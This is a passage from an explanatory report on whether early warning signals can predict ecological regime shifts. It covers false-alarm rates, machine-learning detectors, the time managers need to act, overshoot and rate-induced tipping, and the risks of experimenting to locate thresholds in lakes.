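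The reference lake is also a limited control. Both lakes had the same weather, so the comparison shows that weather didn't cause the signals. But the reference lake was already in the regime that the experimental lake was moving towards, so it can't show how much chlorophyll levels would have fluctuated in a lake of small fish without added bass. Earlier records help a little, because chlorophyll had varied slightly less in the experimental lake than in the reference lake during the three years before the experiment.

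Carpenter and colleagues say they created ideal conditions. They changed the driver slowly, measured often and had a second lake for comparison. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter adds that the method needs intense and continuous monitoring, which may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem. The experiment is good evidence that the signals can appear in a real ecosystem. But it included only one lake that shifted and one that didn't, so it can't show how often a manager who relied on the signals would be wrong.

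### Missed shifts and false alarms

An indicator such as variance goes up and down, so somebody has to decide how large a rise should count as an alarm. With a low threshold, the manager will detect most approaching shifts but will also act on many rises that mean nothing. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but misses more shifts. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, complained that researchers proposing indicators had hardly ever estimated these error rates. Most had tested their methods on systems already known to have shifted, and such tests cannot reveal false alarms.

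Part of the difficulty comes from how researchers calculate the indicators. They have only one lake, not many copies to compare, so they measure variance within a window of time and slide the window along. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so a chance rise in variance in one carries over into the next and looks like a trend. Boettiger and Hastings simulated stable systems and found trends in variance ranging from strong falls to strong rises, not clustered around zero as they had expected.

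They compared the usual indicators with a method that makes its assumptions explicit. For each of three records, they fitted a model of a stable system and a model of a system approaching a fold, then measured how much better the second model explained the data. To estimate error rates, they simulated each fitted model 500 times. They could then set the detection threshold so that 5 per cent of stable systems would cause a false alarm, and count how many approaching shifts each method would detect.

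| Record | Readings | Shifts detected from variance | Shifts detected by comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population under increasing stress | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas driven to extinction in a laboratory | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Glaciation record from Antarctic ice | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

For the water fleas and the ice record, variance was as likely to cause an alarm in a stable system as in one approaching a shift, so an alarm would carry almost no information. Comparing models worked much better, especially with the longest record. These figures favour both methods, because every simulated system approaching a shift had a fold. They particularly favour the model comparison, since the simulations came from the same two models that it compares, and a real lake might follow neither.

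The value of an alarm also depends on how common shifts are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 lakes are approaching a critical transition. With the error rates for variance in the first row of the table, managers would receive 25 correct alarms and 45 false ones, and 75 lakes would tip without an alarm. With the error rates for the model comparison, they would receive 61 correct alarms and the same 45 false ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 lakes were approaching a transition, even the model comparison would give about 6 correct alarms and 50 false ones. The evidence in the previous section suggests that critical transitions are uncommon, which makes false alarms a bigger problem than the experiments alone would indicate.

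The threshold for warning of a shift should depend on how much harm a false alarm or a missed warning would do. Boettiger and Hastings pointed out that ordinary significance testing treats a false alarm as the worse error, which would be a strange choice if a missed warning means losing a fishery. Moving the threshold makes one error less likely but the other more likely, so reducing both requires better data or a better method.

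Managers may find it hardest to get better data when they need it most. Brock and Carpenter (2012), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*, simulated a lake a thousand times as phosphorus built up in the surrounding soil. Their indicators generally rose before the transition, but also became more uncertain as it approached. The full simulations had 10,000 time steps, far more data than most real lakes could supply. Brock and Carpenter also remarked that if researchers knew which variables controlled a transition, they would measure those instead. Statistical signals are most attractive when researchers lack that knowledge, but that is also when it is hardest to know whether the signals apply.

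### Ordinary monitoring records

Managers usually have to work with records collected for other purposes. Lindegren, Dakos and colleagues (2012), in *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts*, asked whether such records could have warned of the shift in the central Baltic Sea in the late 1980s, when climate, overfishing and nutrient pollution together changed the whole food web. They used the average spring biomass of two kinds of copepod, small crustaceans that many of the fish there eat.

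The variance of one copepod rose strongly two years before the shift but stayed within the range of its past values. The variance of the other left its usual range only after the shift. Autocorrelation fell significantly, although it was expected to rise. A measure of how the copepods were distributed across the sea changed a year before the shift, but Lindegren and colleagues warned that this might be natural variation and so a false alarm. Their main window covered ten years with one value a year, so each estimate of variance came from about ten numbers. The method they rated highest showed a change two to four years before the shift, though its designers had intended it for locating shifts after they had happened.

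The Baltic is a single case, and everyone knew that it had shifted. O'Brien and colleagues provided a stronger test, because they included many records with no critical transition. They took 286 series from the monitoring of nine lakes, each following one genus of plankton for between 9 and 30 years. They looked for critical transitions in the total phytoplankton and total zooplankton of each lake, and found them in 4 of these 18 groups. On that basis, they classed 44 series as heading for a critical transition and 242 as not. They cut each of the 44 off before its transition and tested whether they could use the indicators to tell the two sets apart.

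Researchers usually remove seasonal patterns and long-term trends from a record before calculating an indicator, and they can do this in many ways. O'Brien and colleagues tried them all in combination and, for each method of calculating indicators, kept whichever worked best on the lakes that shifted. This favoured the indicators, yet most did no better than chance. The best approach combined information from several genera and compared each new value with the whole record so far. It classified 59 per cent of monthly series and 71 per cent of yearly series correctly, but the uncertainty ranges for both figures included 50 per cent. One common approach, which follows a single genus in a sliding window, classified only 29 per cent of yearly series correctly.

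The test was harsh in some ways. Not every genus in a shifting lake should be expected to slow down, and O'Brien and colleagues had no models to tell them which ones to watch. They also counted other kinds of abrupt change as non-transitions, so an alarm before one of those was treated as a mistake, although a manager might have welcomed it. Still, managers usually don't know which genus to watch or what kind of shift to expect, so the test was close to their real situation. The 286 series came from only nine lakes, so they are far from independent.

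A signal can fail to predict a shift even when the theory behind it holds. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, studied honey bee colonies, which can collapse within a year or two when mites infest them. They first used three models of a colony to check whether recovery should slow before a collapse. In these models, the healthy state shrinks steadily to zero as more foraging bees die. This transition differs from the fold, but recovery still slows as it approaches.

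They then simulated a colony to see how much data a beekeeper would need. With one year of readings, no lasting signal reached statistical significance, however often they sampled. With a record of 10,000 days, signals became detectable after about 1,600 days, or more than four years, which is longer than a colony under attack by mites survives.

Finally, they examined ten real hives in northern Italy. Mites infested five of them, which eventually collapsed, while treatment kept the other five nearly free of mites. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they often rose in the healthy ones too.

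Proverbio and colleagues used a common score called the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well each indicator separated the two groups across every possible position of the bar. The AUC is the chance that a system heading for a shift will show a stronger signal than one that isn't. A perfect indicator scores 1, and tossing a coin scores 0.5. Variance scored 0.32 with daily averages and 0.53 with the full data, and autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A falling average temperature scored highest, at 0.57 and 0.66. With five hives in each group, chance could easily produce any of these scores. When the researchers set the best available bar for average temperature in the full data, all ten hives eventually crossed it, including the five that survived.

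Proverbio and colleagues give several reasons. Bees work to keep their hive warm, so its temperature can stay steady while the colony shrinks. Temperature also falls in autumn in healthy hives. The random variation in the hives was already strongly correlated from one reading to the next, which makes further slowing hard to see. Other systems can have these problems too. If a system actively holds some quantity steady, a manager who watches only that quantity may miss the system's decline.

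### Machine-learning detectors

Variance and autocorrelation each reduce a record to a single number, so a neural network might find patterns that they miss. Several groups have trained networks for this purpose since 2021. Real shifts are too rare to train on, so researchers simulate thousands of systems, some approaching a transition and some not, and train the network to distinguish the two kinds. The network's success on real data depends on how closely the simulations resemble real systems.

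O'Brien and colleagues tried one such network, EWSNet, on their nine lakes, and it was right about 41 per cent of the time. Its errors depended heavily on whether the training data were put on a common scale. Without scaling, EWSNet correctly classified 92 per cent of the monthly series that were heading for a critical transition, but only 20 per cent of those that were not. With scaling, those figures were 12 and 77 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the unscaled version may still be useful if missing a transition is worse than intervening unnecessarily.

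In a collection where 15 per cent of the series were heading for a transition, as in O'Brien and colleagues' data, the unscaled version of EWSNet would give about 234 alarms, of which 40, or 17 per cent, would be correct. A manager who acted on these alarms would do little better than one who intervened in lakes at random. EWSNet's developers recommend tailoring it to each lake, which O'Brien and colleagues did not do, and this may explain part of the poor result.

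Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, trained a network to recognize flickering and tested it on six simulated systems that were not in its training data. In half of the simulations, the system flickered as it approached a transition. In the other half, conditions stayed the same, but the researchers temporarily made the random shocks larger so that variance would rise anyway. Variance scored an AUC of about 0.5 for most of the systems, while the network scored much higher on all six. The network is therefore an advance over variance, at least in simulations.

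There is much less evidence from real data. The network detected flickering in three records, two from dormice entering hibernation and one from Ethiopian lake sediments that show the end of a wet period thousands of years ago. It missed flickering in two other dormouse records. All five records came from systems that changed state, so they can't be used to estimate how often the network raises false alarms. The researchers also filled in points between measurements to make the series long enough for the network. Boettiger and Hastings had warned that this makes neighbouring readings artificially alike.

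*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) contains the broadest comparison so far. It introduces TipPFN, a network trained on about a million simulated tasks to estimate how far a system is from a critical transition. TipPFN can work from one record alone, or a user can also supply example records from the same system, including some that ended in a transition. The researchers compared TipPFN with variance and with several earlier networks, including one by Thomas Bury and colleagues. The table averages each method's AUC scores by type of system.

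| Type of system | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples | Bury's network | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulated transitions, as in training | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| More realistic simulated transitions | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Simulated shifts caused by a fast-changing driver | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Measured systems | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

With two examples, TipPFN had the highest average for every type. Its results for shifts caused by a fast-changing driver are notable because these shifts can happen without slowing down beforehand and its training included none of them. Without examples, it did no better than chance on these shifts and only slightly better than chance on the measured systems.

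The last row covers three very different cases, none of them an ecosystem in the field. TipPFN scored 0.82 with two examples on brain recordings from people with epilepsy, 0.83 on the water-flea extinction experiment from which Boettiger and Hastings took one of their records, and 0.52 on a laboratory experiment on sound driven by heat. Sevinchan and colleagues chose the settings for each method by how well they worked across these same systems, so the scores are probably somewhat higher than a new user would get.

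They also ran TipPFN without examples on six other real records. It indicated instability two minutes before a power failure became apparent, and it estimated the time of collapse in a laboratory culture of cyanobacteria to within about a week. Like the flickering records, these individual successes don't show how often the network would also indicate instability in a power grid that then kept working normally.

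The need for examples is a serious limitation for a manager. Doctors can record many seizures from one patient, and a laboratory can drive one tank of water fleas after another to extinction. But a lake that has never tipped provides no examples, and records from neighbouring lakes may mislead if their feedbacks differ. Simulated examples could substitute for real ones, and for the water fleas they worked at least as well, but producing them requires a good model of the particular system. O’Brien and colleagues ask whether a detector that needs such a model could give a manager any information that the model itself doesn't.

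## Does a warning leave enough time to act?

Even a correct warning is useless if it comes too late. Somebody has to decide what to do about it, carry out the decision, and then wait for the system to respond. A warning helps only if

lead time > time to decide + time to carry out the action + time for the system to respond

Lead time runs from the first usable warning to the last moment at which relief from the driver can still avert the shift.

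Suppose that an indicator for the lake described in the first section gives a warning when loading reaches 0.57. The clear state disappears at 0.61, so if loading rises by 0.02 a year, the manager has two years to reduce it. Agreeing on limits for the farms takes three months, putting them into effect takes six, and another three pass before less phosphorus reaches the water. The reduction therefore comes after one year, a year before the clear state would disappear. Now suppose that loading rises by 0.08 a year. The manager has only six months, but the reduction still takes a year, by which time loading has reached 0.65. Even if agreeing on limits took no time, the reduction would come three months too late.

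A faster driver also leaves less time to check that the warning is real. If officials wait for three more monthly readings to rule out a false alarm, they use up an eighth of the two-year window but half of the six-month one.

### The deadline depends on the action

How long a manager can wait depends on what the manager can do. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, studied this with a model of a sport fishery. The model grew out of whole-lake experiments (Lade and Gross, 2012, *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*). It contains large predatory fish, which anglers catch, and small fish that eat plankton. *Quantifying resilience and the risk of regime shifts under strong correlated noise* describes the feedback in a model of this type. Adult predators keep the small fish scarce, but the small fish eat young predators. If anglers take too many adults,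 the small fish multiply and eat so many of the young that the predators cannot recover.

Biggs and her co-authors compared two drivers of this shift, angling and shoreline building. Managers can reduce angling quickly, but they can only gradually restore the fish habitat that building destroys. Managers could still avert a shift driven by angling after it was under way, but they had to act well before the shift when building was the driver.

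The indicators rose sharply only once a shift had begun. That was early enough to cut back angling but usually too late to restore the shoreline. Carpenter said in Environmental Protection's *Does Nature Have Leading Indicators of Disaster?* (2009) that such indicators can detect a collapse in time to avert it if intervention is swift, but not if there are delays.

A simpler lake shows how far apart the deadlines can be. Singh, Quinn and colleagues (2018), in *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques to provide an early*, warning signal, used this rule for the phosphorus concentration X from one year to the next:

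X(next) = X − 0.42X + X²/(1 + X²) + a

The lake loses 42 per cent of its phosphorus each year. In the equation, the fraction is the phosphorus recycled from the sediment, and a is the amount people add. Once X passes 0.54, the lake turns murky even if people add nothing more. If X starts at 0.05 and people add 0.06 every year, X passes 0.54 in year 22. The table gives the last year each action can begin and still keep the lake clear.

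| Action | Latest year to begin | Concentration in that year |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all emissions at once | 21 | 0.51 |
| Halve emissions at once | 18 | 0.40 |
| Reduce emissions by 0.005 each year until they reach zero | 17 | 0.37 |
| Reduce emissions by 0.002 each year until they reach zero | 12 | 0.28 |
| Cut emissions by a quarter at once | 11 | 0.27 |

A manager who can only phase out emissions over thirty years has to begin when the concentration is about half the critical level. Waiting also makes the task harder, because the lake can take in 0.043 a year without getting worse at a concentration of 0.30, but only 0.010 at 0.50.

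Biggs and colleagues suggested that researchers work out a critical level for each indicator, so that managers could act when the indicator reached it instead of looking for a noticeable rise. They proposed an indicator for this purpose that compares the strength of slow and fast fluctuations. A fixed level would save time, but someone would first have to establish the right level for each lake.

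*Turning back from the brink*, the Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary of the study, advises more generally against trial and error that waits for evidence of harm before acting, because by then it is often too late. This is a serious objection to adaptive management wherever the driver is slow to change. A manager of such a system can still learn from results, but they have to be results other than the harm itself.

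### Delays inside the system

Some of the delay may be beyond anyone's control. Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, simulated a lake using values estimated for Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. They compared phosphorus that a factory discharges straight into the water with phosphorus that farmers put on the land. In each case they raised the input slowly for 300 years, during which the lake turned murky, and then stopped it completely. The lake recovered fairly quickly when the phosphorus came from the factory, but much more slowly when it came from the farmland.

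The soil caused the difference, because in the model the amount of phosphorus that leaches into the lake each year is proportional to the amount stored in the soil. When the farmers stop adding phosphorus, the flow into the lake therefore stays the same at first and falls only as the amount in the soil slowly declines.

Contamin and Ellison tested six indicators on this lake. The best one tracked fast fluctuations. Harvard Forest (2009), the research centre where they worked, reported that it gave more than 20 simulated years of warning. Even a manager who could act quickly and drastically needed at least 20 years' warning to bring the chance of a shift below 5 per cent. With more realistic management, action had to begin at least 25 to 40 years ahead. The warning time needed grew exponentially as the response became slower or weaker. The indicators also became much less useful as the lake's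 natural variability increased.

A manager with a good model of the lake might hope to do better by refitting the model to each new reading and using it to forecast. Singh and colleagues tested four ways to do this. They simulated a lake that would turn murky, added errors to the readings, and gave each method the correct form of the equation but not the correct parameter values. At the start, every method overestimated how much pollution the lake could withstand. Emissions began at zero and rose every 20 years. After year 45, even stopping all emissions could not keep the lake clear.

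All four methods initially estimated the chance of a shift at slightly above 50 per cent. The estimates from the ensemble Kalman filter and the particle filter then rose gradually, giving a weak but correct signal. The estimate from Markov chain Monte Carlo fell for the first two decades, then rose steeply in the third. A manager relying on it might have allowed more pollution during those first two decades. None of the methods reliably reached near-certainty by year 45.

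Singh and colleagues found that the methods learned fastest close to the shift. When they kept emissions low enough for the lake to stay clear, no method identified the correct numbers, even after 100 years. As with the lake in the first section, readings at low concentrations reveal little about where the threshold lies.

Three of the methods estimated the critical concentration fairly well by year 45, so a manager would have had a little time to act. In practice there would probably be even less, because the simulated lake had no random shocks and the point of no return assumed that people could stop all emissions at once. As the table of deadlines shows, weaker actions have to begin earlier, when these methods' estimates are less accurate.

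### A bloom stopped in time

The best evidence that a warning can leave enough time comes from Michael Pace and colleagues, who in 2015 used the same two Michigan lakes as the bass experiment. *Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019) describes what they did. From 1 June, the researchers added phosphorus and nitrogen to the experimental lake every day to cause an algal bloom. Sensors took readings every five minutes there and in the neighbouring lake, which received no fertilizer. On 29 June the indicators crossed limits the team had set in advance, and the team stopped adding nutrients.

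According to the University of Virginia (2017), where Pace works, the algae then declined, and the lake soon resembled its unfertilized neighbour. A third lake, which the researchers kept fertilizing, developed a large bloom. Pace said the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom.

Two weeks was enough because all three delays were short. The team had agreed beforehand on what would count as a warning, so nobody had to debate it. All the extra nutrients came from the researchers, who could stop adding them the same day. Algae reproduce within hours or days, so the lake responded quickly. The researchers could also compare it with the unfertilized lake, which most managers can't do. None of this would be true of a large lake surrounded by farms whose soil has been storing phosphorus for decades.

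It is unclear how much the halt achieved. In the record that Batt and colleagues analysed, chlorophyll in the experimental lake had its main peak around 9 to 19 June and was already low when the fertilizing stopped. By that measure, the halt cannot have ended the first peak, though it may well have prevented a larger bloom like the one in the third lake. The researchers tested the halt in only one lake, so nobody knows whether stopping two weeks later would also have worked. An algal bloom that fades within weeks once nutrients stop is also easier to reverse than a regime shift with strong hysteresis.

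Pace limited the conclusion to lakes where people can quickly cut nutrients or treat the algae. He added that it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start to prevent a bloom.

To test whether the warning had depended on such frequent readings, Batt and colleagues averaged the data over an hour, a day and two days, and calculated autocorrelation for each version. The gap between the two lakes widened sharply at around the same time in every version, between about 19 and 24 June. A manager could therefore have had much the same warning from one reading a day, which makes monitoring cheaper.

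But more frequent readings may not give an earlier warning. Each estimate of autocorrelation used the previous 28 days of data, so it partly reflected the lake's behavior weeks earlier. For a simulated lake in which phosphorus moves slowly between water and sediment, Batt and colleagues used a window of 28 years. Somebody would have to start monitoring such a lake decades before anyone suspected a problem.

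### Crossing a threshold and coming back

So far the deadline has mostly come before the threshold. In some systems, the driver can pass its threshold and return without causing a shift, which gives the manager extra time. The equation from the previous section shows why:

dx/dt = m − x²

The stable state disappears when m falls below zero, but x doesn't collapse immediately. If m is −0.01 and x is near zero, x falls at a rate of only about 0.01. If m rises above zero again soon enough, x returns to the stable state.

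Suppose that m follows a parabola, falling to a lowest value of −d and spending a total time T below zero. The equation then has an exact solution, and the system returns to its original regime if

d × T² < 4

If the product is greater than 4, the system tips.

| Deepest overshoot, d | Longest safe time below zero, T |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 |
| 0.04 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 |

To avoid a regime shift, an overshoot of the threshold that is four times as deep has to end in half the time. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber published this "inverse-square law" in 2019. *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to global warming and argued that the world could temporarily exceed a climate threshold without causing a shift, provided the overshoot is short compared with the time the affected part of the climate takes to respond.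 Slow systems, such as the Atlantic overturning circulation, therefore allow longer overshoots than fast ones.

A slow system can also look safe after it has passed a critical level. In one of Batt and colleagues' simulations, the flow of phosphorus into a lake rose steadily for 200 years. It passed the critical level after about 170 years, but the lake responded so slowly that no abrupt change followed in the remaining 30. When the researchers instead raised the flow in steps and held each step for 200 years, the lake did shift. In the first simulation, a manager who watched only the water would have had 30 years of apparent evidence that the higher flow was safe.

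Some overshoots are long or large enough to cause a shift. Mendez and Farazmand (2020), in *Investigating climate tipping points under various emission reduction and carbon capture scenarios*, used a model in which the temperature jumps by about six degrees Celsius once carbon dioxide passes roughly 478 parts per million. They found that a temporary rise in carbon dioxide could set off this jump even if the concentration later fell. The figures come from a simple model of the planet's energy balance and are not a forecast, but the result shows that a plan that ends at a safe level can still cause a shift along the way.

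The rule for d and T ignores random shocks, which could push the system into a different regime while its margin is small or absent. To use the rule, a manager would also need to know where the threshold is and how fast the system responds. A manager who knew both would rarely have crossed the threshold by accident. Managers who don't know both have a reason to reverse the driver quickly, even after it seems to have crossed the threshold, because they may still be able to avoid the shift.

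### Shifts caused by speed alone

In other systems, no level of the driver is dangerous, but changing it too fast causes a shift. Researchers call this rate-induced tipping. For example, the climate that suits a forest may move north as the world warms. If it moves slowly, seedlings establish themselves further north and the forest moves too. If it moves the same distance quickly, the ground around the old trees may become unsuitable for seedlings before new forest has grown further north.

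A small change to the previous equation produces this behaviour:

dx/dt = m − (x − c)²

Here m stays fixed, and c is the driver. The stable state is at c + √m and the threshold is at c − √m, so both move when c does. If c stops at any level, however high, there is still a stable state for the system to occupy. Now let c rise at a speed v, and let y be the distance between x and c. Then

dy/dt = (m − v) − y²

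This is the earlier equation with m − v in place of m. If v is less than m, the system follows slightly behind the moving stable state. If v is greater than m, the system cannot keep up and tips if the rise continues for long enough.

If m is 0.25, the stable state is 0.5 above c and the threshold is 0.5 below c. When c rises by 0.2 per unit of time, x settles at 0.22 above c and rises with it. When c rises by 0.3 per unit of time, x falls behind and crosses the threshold after about ten units of time, when c has risen by about 3. At the slower speed, c could rise by 300 without causing a shift.

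A manager can protect this system by limiting how fast c rises, but not by limiting its level. If c starts rising at a rate of 0.3, the system will recover if the manager stops the rise within the first ten time units, even without reversing it. At a rate of 0.55, the manager has less than three time units.

Whether the manager gets a warning depends on how the speed changes. The system recovers from small disturbances at a rate of 2√(m − v), so if v increases gradually towards m, recovery slows and the usual indicators may detect this. If v jumps from 0.1 to 0.3, recovery is still fairly quick just before the jump, so the indicators have nothing to detect. This may partly explain why TipPFN, the neural network in the previous section, did so poorly on such shifts when given no examples. A manager who had raised c many times at 0.1 would have a long record of safe increases but no test of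 what happens at 0.3.

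## Is it wise to experiment to find a threshold?

A manager with no record of how a lake behaves under higher loadings or faster change could get one by trying those conditions. Adaptive management recommends such experiments for most uncertainties. Thresholds are harder, because the most informative tests are usually the ones that might push the system across the threshold.

### Where a test is informative

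The middle row of the table repeats the first section's example from Bond and Loomis's lake, in which loading is 0.30 and the manager thinks critical concentrations of 0.2 and 0.7 equally likely. The other rows start from different concentrations. The last column gives the manager's belief that the critical concentration is 0.2 after a reading that exactly matches that hypothesis's prediction.

| Concentration now | Next reading if the threshold is 0.2 | Next reading if the threshold is 0.7 | Belief in 0.2 afterwards |
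|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 73% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 50% |

The random shocks have a variance of 0.02, and the two predictions in the middle row are 0.2 apart. A reading of 0.57 is therefore e^(0.2² / (2 × 0.02)), or about 2.7, times as likely if the threshold is 0.2 as it is under the alternative. If the two thresholds were equally likely before the reading, the probability that the threshold is 0.2 rises to 2.7/3.7, or 73 per cent.

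In the other two rows, the lake recycles the same amount of phosphorus under both hypotheses, so no number of readings there will change the manager's belief. Readings can show which threshold is correct only when the lake is between the two levels, and by then it has already tipped if the lower threshold is correct.

Loading does not affect how informative the next reading is, because the two predictions differ by 0.2 however much people add. It matters because it determines what state the lake will be in for the reading after that.

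Even between the two levels, a useful test would take several periods. With shocks this large, a single reading favours the wrong hypothesis about one time in four, and five readings taken together still do so about 6 per cent of the time.

Usually there are more than two possible thresholds. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) models a resource that tips irreversibly if its reserves fall to an unknown level. The manager draws on the reserves, which also rise and fall at random. The manager risks tipping the resource, and learns more about where the tipping point is, only when reserves fall below their previous low.

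Suppose the lowest level so far is 60 and the tipping point is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 60. Letting reserves fall to 54 has a one-in-ten chance of tipping the system, and if it doesn't tip, the manager can rule out a tenth of the possible tipping points. The two figures are the same because a successful test rules out exactly the tipping points that would have made it fail. If the test succeeds, lowering reserves by another six units carries a risk of one in nine, and the six after that one in eight. To halve the original range, the manager has to accept an even chance of tipping the system.

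When reserves are at their lowest level so far, this model has three cases. In the first, the best policy is to let reserves recover and extract only what exceeds a limit, which depends on the record low. In the second, it is to extract a large amount at once and then follow that rule. In the third, no best policy exists. The manager would like to bring reserves down immediately to a chosen level but stop if they tip on the way, and extracting everything at once leaves no chance to stop. The closest alternative is to extract very fast, but not all at once, to find the tipping point as soon as possible.

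The model assumes that the tipping point stays fixed and that the manager notices at once when the system tips, but neither is guaranteed. Décamps and colleagues mention other models in which a catastrophe becomes visible only some time after the system crosses the tipping point, so a new low that looked safe may not have been. If the tipping point moves, a level that was safe twenty years ago may no longer be safe.

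### Learning from the safe side

The conflict is less severe if recycling grows gradually, because the manager then gets some evidence before the lake tips. Dechert, O'Donnell and Brock (2007) solved a model of phosphorus in a lake in which the manager does not know one parameter and updates beliefs about it by Bayes' rule. In their solution, the lake can reach more than one long-run outcome, depending on its starting phosphorus level, but the manager learns the parameter fully from any starting level.

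How quickly a manager could learn where the threshold is while staying on the safe side of it is a separate question. In the lake model that Singh and colleagues used, recycling follows X²/(1 + X²) and the lake tips at a concentration X of 0.54. Suppose recycling might instead follow the steeper curve X⁴/(1 + X⁴), which would put the threshold at 0.87.

| Concentration | Recycling if the threshold is 0.54 | Recycling if the threshold is 0.87 | Difference |
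|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| 0.4 | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.113 |

The number of readings needed to tell two predictions apart rises with the inverse square of the gap between them. With the same shocks, a manager at 0.1 therefore needs about 130 times as many readings as a manager at 0.4. A manager who takes one reading a year can learn safely in principle, but in practice has to go most of the way to the lower threshold.

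Carpenter (2003), in *Regime Shifts in Lake Ecosystems*, came to a similar view from simulations of a single lake. Each year a simulated manager measured phosphorus in the water and the sediment, refitted a model and set a target for the next year's phosphorus inputs. Carpenter chose assumptions that made the threshold easier to find than it would be in reality. Even so, he concluded that anticipating a regime shift without causing one is very difficult, and that the most informative experiments are those that cause one. Simple precautionary rules could keep the lake clear, but they were not always compatible with experimenting on it.

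### What the information is worth

Whether the experiment is worth the risk depends on what the manager would do with the answer. Bond and Loomis calculated this for their lake. If the manager knows the threshold is 0.7, the best long-run concentration is about 0.51, which leaves a margin for shocks. If the threshold is known to be 0.2, the best concentration is about 0.68, well inside the murky regime. The lake's shocks are large enough to keep pushing cleaner water past 0.2, so it is better to accept murky water and let farming continue.

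They found that experimentation, meaning any departure from the passive manager's loading, is not worthwhile if the manager puts the chance of the lower threshold at 40 per cent or less. When that chance is between 45 and 95 per cent and the lake is between the two levels, the active manager adds more phosphorus than the passive one. But in some narrower ranges of belief, with the lake below 0.2 or above 0.7, the active manager experiments by adding less, probably because a lower loading then makes it more likely that the lake will be between the two levels at the next reading.

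The expected gains were small. Bond and Loomis also simulated both managers over a hundred years, 1,000 times for each threshold. The active manager did better in 89 per cent of runs when the threshold was 0.7, but in only 45 per cent when it was 0.2. The active manager's average return was slightly higher in both cases, but not significantly. Bond and Loomis think the poor result at the lower threshold comes from the extra phosphorus, since the harm grows with the square of the concentration.

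The gains are small partly because the passive manager also learns. The best long-run concentrations, 0.51 and 0.68, both lie between the two possible thresholds, so ordinary management already tests the hypotheses. In two example simulations, beliefs settled on the true threshold within 19 periods when it was 0.2 and within 31 when it was 0.7. In the second simulation, the two managers held identical beliefs throughout. A manager who cared more about clean water and kept the lake at 0.10 would learn nothing from ordinary management. Deliberate testing would then be more useful, but it would also mean leaving a safe concentration.

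The calculation also depends on the murky lake being tolerable. Ignoring shocks, a period at 0.51 is worth 0.40 in Bond and Loomis's units if the threshold is 0.7, and a period at 0.68 is worth 0.13 if the threshold is 0.2. The manager is worse off with the lower threshold but still gets some benefit, and would have let that lake turn murky anyway, so an experiment that tips it does little harm. The same reasoning would not justify a test on a lake that supplies a city's drinking water.

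Rogers (2013), in *Managing ecological systems with unknown threshold locations*, concluded more generally that a manager who counts the value of information will usually accept a greater risk of crossing the threshold than one who doesn't. This held whatever the manager initially believed about the threshold's location, and for each kind of ecosystem dynamics Rogers considered. The manager's calculation includes the cost of crossing, so accepting the extra risk isn't careless. But if the manager has underestimated that cost, counting the value of information makes the error more dangerous.

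### How learning can lead to collapse

So far, the manager's list of hypotheses has included the true one. Peterson, Carpenter and Brock (2003) studied a manager whose list omits it, in *Uncertainty and the management of multistate ecosystems: an apparently rational route to collapse*. This manager learns from each observation and chooses the policy with the highest expected value, but still repeatedly collapses the lake.

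According to Bond and Loomis, that manager weighs two models, one in which the lake never recycles phosphorus and one in which it always does. The real lake recycles phosphorus only when its concentration is high. While the water is clear, each reading tends to make the model without recycling look more likely, and that model has no threshold.

Combining these two models with Bond and Loomis's payoffs and shocks shows how the collapse can happen. The best policy sets the loading to give an expected concentration of 0.68. If the manager starts with even odds on the two models, that expectation includes half of the possible recycling. A clear lake has no recycling, so its concentration averages only 0.58. Because the readings are lower than expected, the manager gradually gives less weight to the model with recycling and raises the loading, and the average approaches 0.68. Shocks push the lake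 past 0.7 in nearly half of all periods at 0.68, compared with about one in five at 0.58.

The evidence that made the manager confident also makes the mistake slow to correct. After ten clear readings, the odds against recycling are typically about 22,000 to 1. If the lake then turns murky, it takes about ten murky readings to bring the odds back to even. Eventually the manager cuts loading, the lake clears, and new readings again begin to favour the model without recycling. A manager who knew about the threshold at 0.7 would aim for 0.51, where shocks cross the threshold in only about one period in eleven.

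Boettiger (2012), in *Robust control uncertainty reading notes*, found the collapse unsurprising. One model describes the lake near its clear state and the other describes it near its murky state, but no weighted mixture of them behaves like a lake that switches between the two. He thought this made the example clever, but it limits what the example can prove. Peterson and his co-authors showed that learning can fail badly when the true model is missing from the list, not that learning about thresholds must fail. Bond and Loomis's manager has the right model on the list and finds it.

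A real manager can't check whether the list of models is complete, though. One precaution is to include a model with a threshold even when a simpler model fits all the data. If a lake has always been clear, the data provide no evidence against a threshold above the highest concentration so far. A manager who includes such a model will therefore keep giving it some weight, however long the lake stays clear.

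### When to stop testing

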